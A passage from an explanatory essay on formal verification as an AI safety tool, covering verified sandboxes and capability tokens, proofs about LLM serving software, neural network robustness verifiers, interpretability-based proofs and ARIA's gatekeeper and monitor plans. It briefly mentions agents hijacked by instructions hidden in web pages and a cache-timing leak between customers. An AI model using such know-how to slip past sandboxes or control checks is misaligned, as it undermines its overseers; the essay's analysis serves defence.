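| Isolation, cryptography and access control | No program can change another's data without permission | Usually well |
| Servers that run models | The server returns what the model's formula gives | Well, apart from rounding and timing |
| The trained network | No tiny change to this photo changes its label | It captures a small part |
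| AI acting in the world | The tank never overflows if the rain stays below a limit | It depends on the description of the world |

### Components around the model

Isolation can be proved without reasoning about the AI itself. seL4's integrity theorem and the sandbox theorem for xv6 apply to any program that runs on those kernels, including an AI agent, however it was trained.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) wants to extend this approach. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives the example of a runtime in which each agent holds unforgeable tokens for the tools, files and network addresses it may use. The theorem would be that an agent can use only those resources and can give its helpers access only to those resources. The design assumes that an attacker may already control the agent, for instance through instructions hidden in a web page.

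With such a runtime, a company could prove that its file assistant never deletes anything in a folder for which it has no token. The proof would not need a definition of agreement, the hardest part of the earlier specification. But an assistant that has the token can still delete the wrong file, and an agent with permission to send email can send a fraudulent one. ARIA acknowledges this limit in another example, a system that runs every model output through a series of checks. It calls the claim "structural" because the theorem would show that no output skips the checks, but would not show that the checks catch what they should.

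Cryptographic code can have nearly complete specifications. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) shows a function from curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library written in Rust. The library calculates with remainders after division by the prime p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. These numbers are too long for one machine word, so the code splits each into five parts. Because 2²⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by p, the code can multiply any overflow from the top part by 19 and add it to the bottom part.

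The same trick works with small numbers. Dividing 100 by 97 leaves 3, so to reduce 245, one can multiply its hundreds digit, 2, by 3 and add 45. This gives 51, the remainder of 245 after division by 97. The specification of the Rust function requires the output to have the same remainder as the input and each of the output's five parts to stay within a bound. It covers the arithmetic completely but not the function's running time, which could reveal a secret.

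Tegmark's team has people write the specifications, AI agents write the proofs, and people check the proofs for readability and ease of maintenance. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a similar process for cryptographic code in production use. Tools translate the Rust code into Lean, existing libraries supply the mathematical specifications, and two AI provers work on the proofs. Anyone who relies on the result also has to trust the translation, a step that the machine-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem did not need.

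Otherwise, the optimistic lesson of Feit–Thompson applies well to this kind of software. The statements to be proved are short, AI can supply the proofs, and proofs about different cryptographic libraries can reuse the same theorems about remainders and finite fields.

### ARIA's bet on cyber defence

ARIA is offering £20 million to test whether AI can make formal verification practical for security on a large scale. It plans to give three to six teams about £2.5 to £3.5 million each to build software for real use and prove its main security properties. The targets include network boundaries of critical infrastructure, the software that runs AI models, and proof kernels.

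ARIA argues that attackers have the advantage only because of the way people build software now. Defenders have to close every hole because an attacker needs only one. An attack on code works by driving it into a state its designers did not intend, so if the designers specify which behaviour is acceptable and prove that the code stays within it, there are no holes left to exploit.

The argument is sound for attacks that the specification and its assumptions cover. ARIA excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit bad configuration, tamper with suppliers or measure physical side effects such as timing. It estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30 to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

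ARIA also warns in the call that specifications may be incomplete and assumptions may fail in use. Each eight-week cycle therefore includes a week for an independent team to try to break the verified software, between six weeks of building and a week of review. This is a sensible response to the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found at the edges of verified systems. ARIA planned to start the first projects in September 2026, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page lists a further deadline for proposals on 31 October, so there is little to judge yet.

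### Servers that run models

Donaldson and his collaborators in London and Lausanne have ARIA funding for Keystone, a project to verify the software that serves large language models. Such a model reads text as a sequence of tokens and gives every possible next token a score. Most are transformers, a type of network whose calculation has an exact mathematical definition. Write F for that calculation, w for the weights and t₁, …, tₙ for the tokens so far. The specification is then:

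server(w, t₁, …, tₙ) = F(w, t₁, …, tₙ)

Donaldson points out that few large software systems have such a clean specification. The equation does not require the model's answers to be true or harmless, so a server that faithfully runs a dangerous model satisfies it.

The server is complicated because calculating F directly would be slow. For each new token, a transformer uses intermediate results, called keys and values, from all the earlier tokens. Servers store these results to avoid recomputing them. With paged attention, they store them in small blocks scattered across memory and keep a table of which blocks belong to which request. A refinement proof would need an invariant, much like the one for the ring buffer, that reading the blocks in the order of the table gives exactly the keys and values the formula requires.

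Prefix caching lets requests that begin with the same text share blocks. The proof has to show that the shared text is identical, and that the server never reuses a block for something else while a request still needs it. Otherwise one customer's text could influence another customer's answer. Even a correct cache can leak information, because a request gets a faster response if its opening is already in memory. A customer could time responses to find out whether somebody else had recently sent the same text. The equation above does not include time, so a server with this leak can satisfy it.

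With continuous batching, the server processes many requests together and lets new ones join as others finish. This can change an individual answer because of rounding, although it would not in exact arithmetic. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1000 + 4 to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8, which it rounds to 1010. A graphics processor splits long sums among many small units, and how it splits them can depend on how many requests are in the batch. The same question may therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one the server picks, and everything after that token may change too.

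No real server satisfies the equation exactly, so the specification has to allow for rounding errors. It could require every score to be within some distance δ of the true one. The server would then rank the right token first whenever that token's true score leads by more than 2δ, but might get the order wrong when the lead is smaller. A worst-case proof has to allow for all the rounding errors pushing in the same direction, so the smallest δ that people can prove may be too large to be useful. Alternatively, the specification could fix the order of every addition and require one exact result, but the server could then no longer choose the fastest method for each batch.

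Allowing any order keeps the server fast but weakens isolation. The order can depend on other customers' requests, so an answer could carry a little information about them. seL4's developers had the same difficulty when they proved confidentiality.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* suggests a way to reduce the problem. The paper reports that modern serving software is often deterministic, although its results vary with the conditions of the run. Someone with the right information about the original run can repeat it and get exactly the same bits. A specification could therefore treat those conditions, such as the makeup of the batch, as further inputs to F. That specification would be longer and less elegant than Donaldson's, but a real server could satisfy it.

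A customer would still not know whether the company was running the verified server. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that users of hosted models have little protection against a provider that quietly substitutes a different model. Comparing outputs is an unreliable test because different processors round numbers differently.

Memory safety is a more modest goal that avoids the trouble with rounding. SecWest's *AI Security at Scale*, a talk about flaws in serving software, describes model files in which each field is valid by itself but the fields are inconsistent with each other. A file might give a table's length as 1,000 entries but contain only 900. Code that uses the stated length will then read 100 entries from memory that holds something else. The claim that no file makes the server read outside its own data can be stated and proved without reference to the accuracy of the scores.

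Gonthier's team spent years finding definitions that were both faithful and convenient, and whoever builds Keystone will need the same skill to decide when two outputs count as the same. Group theory won't help them decide, since two elements of a group are either equal or not. Donaldson presents Keystone as a plan, so it isn't yet evidence that people can verify a fast server.

### Small changes to a picture

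Nobody writes a network's weights by hand. Training adjusts them until the outputs fit a large set of examples, so there is no programmer's plan to compare them with. Researchers instead pick properties that they can state, most often local robustness. Take a network that gives an image x a score fⱼ(x) for each label j, and an image x₀ to which it gives the label c. The network is robust at x₀ within a distance ε if:

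for every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every position i, f_c(x) > fⱼ(x) for every label j ≠ c

The claim is that changing each brightness value by at most ε never changes the label. Testing cannot establish this because there are too many images to check. A small colour image has 3,072 brightness values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

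Bound propagation covers all of them at once by calculating how large or small each neuron's output can get. Consider a network with one input x, which measures how far a pixel's brightness has moved from its original value. It has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x)

The correct label leads the only other label by m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. The network is robust if m stays above zero.

If x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, each neuron's output is between 0 and 0.5. The lead m is then at least 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which proves robustness. If x can range from −1 to 1, each output can reach 1, and the same calculation gives only m ≥ −0.5. The network is still robust, but this method cannot prove it because it allows for both neurons reaching 1 together, although h₁ does so only at x = 1 and h₂ only at x = −1.

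A better method keeps track of x. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above the line (1 + x)/2, and h₂ is never above the line (1 − x)/2. When we add the two lines, x cancels, leaving h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. So m ≥ 0.5, which proves robustness on the wider range.

In a larger network, each layer makes the bounds looser. When they become too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases. In the example, it could treat x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately, because the output of each neuron is exactly a straight line on each side. But n neurons that need splitting can produce 2ⁿ cases. No method is likely to be fast for every network, because even networks with one hidden layer can encode hard logical puzzles.

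### What current verifiers can do

Researchers compare their neural network verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. Eleven teams took part, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting. It reported proofs of 1,982 properties and counterexamples to 1,182, together 94% of the problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months using Claude Code, so AI is reducing the work of building verifiers as well as of writing proofs.

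The networks vary greatly in size, and so do the changes that the verifiers have to consider.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values |

The number of parameters can be a misleading guide to how hard a network is to verify, since checking changes to one pixel of an image is much easier than checking changes to all of them. The vision transformers probably give a better idea of how hard modern networks are to verify. Their designers gave them only two or three layers to make verification manageable, and the resulting networks label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A language model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 100,000 times their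 size. The 94% also depends on which problems people submit, so it doesn't show that verifiers can handle 94% of networks in use.

People can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks become less accurate. One network in the competition labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier can prove that 66% keep the right label when each pixel value changes by up to 2/255. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%. Across six such networks, 5% of 60,000 proof attempts timed out after 1,000 seconds.

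These proofs are also less trustworthy than proofs checked by Lean or Coq. Eight of the thirteen tools at least once gave a wrong answer or claimed a counterexample but failed to supply it. A bug in one early-stage tool caused 955 such results, and even the winner had one. The organisers hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

Rounding also causes trouble, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the network runs on rounded ones. The organisers now give full points for a counterexample that misses the required output by no more than 0.0001. They do not count it against a tool that claimed to prove the property, so two tools can earn points for opposite answers.

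A more basic weakness is that robustness captures little of what people want. A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust. When inputs have a direct physical meaning, as in the aircraft networks, people can specify how a network should behave across whole ranges of situations, but this is much harder for language. One set of problems in the competition concerns sentences in which a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks that a small classifier gives the right answer for every point in a box around those lists. The theorem does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box or the language model that produced the numbers.

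The six years spent machine-checking the Feit–Thompson proof are a poor guide to the effort a robustness proof needs, because the Feit–Thompson proof doesn't depend on any long computation, while a robustness proof is almost entirely computation. AI can write a faster verifier, as Vibecheck shows, but proving a claim about how a system handles one photo still doesn't prove that the system has good judgement.

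### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases by using their structure. Nobody could check every group of odd order one by one, but Feit and Thompson found an argument that applies to all of them. If researchers understood how a network works, they might be able to replace a long computation with a similar argument.

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts do. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, researchers turn an explanation E of a network with weights θ into a program V that calculates a guaranteed lower bound:

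V(θ, E) ≤ the network's accuracy

The goal is a bound close to the true accuracy and a short calculation. Suppose a network is meant to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running it on every possible list takes 64⁴ runs, about 16.8 million. If the explanation of how it works is that it gives the largest number most of its attention and then copies that number to the output, much of the proof can compare numbers two at a time, and there are only 64² = 4,096 pairs.

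Gross and colleagues found that understanding the network better allowed shorter proofs, and that explanations closer to what the network does gave better bounds. However, they could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much. The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors". A network's weights follow a neat pattern only approximately, and the deviations have no pattern. A short proof cannot include a separate calculation for each deviation, so it must use the worst case for all of them. These worst-case errors add up from step to step until the bound is useless.

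Follow-up work has stayed with small networks. Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to multiply elements of a group. For the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, their proof ran three times as fast as checking every product and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This is progress in explaining those networks, but a threefold speedup would make little difference for a language model.

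Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce. His team has shifted from that goal to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Translating a network's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic uses such tools in its monitors, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. A description in English may help someone notice a problem, but it cannot replace E in a proof.

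Agents could formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem in weeks or months because two books already explained why it was true. No such book exists for a large neural network, and research on small networks suggests that part of what a network does may have no short explanation.

### Proofs about conduct in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general three-part plan for obtaining guarantees about how an AI system affects people and things. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

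A water tank illustrates the plan. The tank overflows at 10 centimetres, and a neural network controls its drain. The world model has the rain adding at most 1 centimetre a minute and the open drain removing 2. The specification is that the tank never overflows. Suppose the verifier proves, by bound propagation, that the network opens the drain whenever the level is above 8. If the level starts at or below 9, it stays there:

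- From a level of at most 8, one minute of rain brings it to at most 9.
- From a level between 8 and 9, it goes to at most 9 + 1 − 2 = 8.

This proof covers every sequence of showers that the model allows, and it does not require explaining how the network works. If a storm adds 4 centimetres a minute, the tank overflows, but the theorem is still true because the model does not allow that much rain.

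For less predictable systems, the guarantee can be a limit on probability. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan for the ARIA programme that she directs, proposes comparing the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. If nobody knows which of several world models is right, the proof can cover all of them. One way to write this is:

for every world model v in the set, Pᵥ(harm if the AI acts) ≤ Pᵥ(harm if it does nothing) + δ

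In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that proof is the only route to guaranteed control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In their scheme, computers would run only code that comes with a proof that it meets human requirements. They hoped that AI would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which people could then verify. Research on explaining networks has had limited results so far, which counts against that hope for now.

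Andrew Dickson (2024) argues against the whole approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that a proof about the physical world is at best a proof about an approximation that holds for a short time. The threats that worry people most, such as an engineered pandemic, depend on biology and human behaviour that nobody can model accurately enough. Even a perfect model would need impossible measurements of the starting conditions. He doubts that AI will remove these obstacles before it becomes dangerous itself. He adds that a mathematical proof can be checked anywhere, but a guarantee about a physical machine requires someone to keep inspecting it.

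Part of this repeats Fetzer's argument, which is not conclusive because the proof about the tank only has to assume a limit on the rain, not predict the weather. Supporters of the approach want cautious models of this kind, with wide margins instead of exact predictions. Ammann's plan also includes monitors that check whether events still fit the model, and a simpler backup controller that can take over if they don't. For the tank, a sensor could detect the storm and close an inlet.

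That reply works when a few measurable quantities matter and a safe fallback exists. It does not help much with an AI that gives advice to millions of people, because nobody knows which quantities to measure or what margin would be wide enough. A model that included every way the advice might cause harm would probably rule out all advice. Dickson has the stronger argument in such cases, and the AI-written proofs of 2026 do not weaken it, because his main objection was not that proofs are laborious to write. The two sides nearly agree, since Ammann writes that people who receive a proof need good reason to believe it is about the system in front of them.

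### What the proponents built next

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a £59 million programme that initially focused on AI that acts in the world. The original plan included a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system take an action only if there was a proof that the action met a specification. ARIA intended to spend £18 million on machine learning for this purpose and to test the result in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials.

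ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme in late 2025. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. He proposed a verified firewall as the new demonstration, partly because results come sooner in information technology. Another reason, according to Ammann, is that governments now seem less likely to agree in time to require gatekeepers. The £18 million went instead to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

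Tegmark's group has moved in the same direction. The verified projects in his 2026 slides include a cryptography library, a storage system and the zlib rewrite in Lean. It is also helping to organise Signal Shot, which starts with Signal's protocols and individual functions and leaves connecting the two for later.

Dalrymple's reasons concern timing, and Ammann still plans to move on to power grids, transport and medical devices, so neither change is an admission that the critics were right. But the work has moved to areas where specifications already exist, and none of these documents presents a proof about how a general-purpose AI behaves.

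Ammann's plan treats the missing specifications as a separate research problem, which includes how people who disagree can settle on an acceptable level of risk and how tools can help them notice assumptions they have forgotten to state. The Feit–Thompson project, which started from settled definitions, had no similar tasks. In that project, a failed proof often exposed a mistake, but a wrong limit on rainfall doesn't make a proof fail, so people have to find the error by measuring the rain.

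If proofs took less work, the tank's owners could verify a new controller whenever they changed the network, or compare the guarantees for several possible storms. They would still have to decide how severe a storm to plan for, and whether protecting the houses below the tank justifies the cost of a larger drain.
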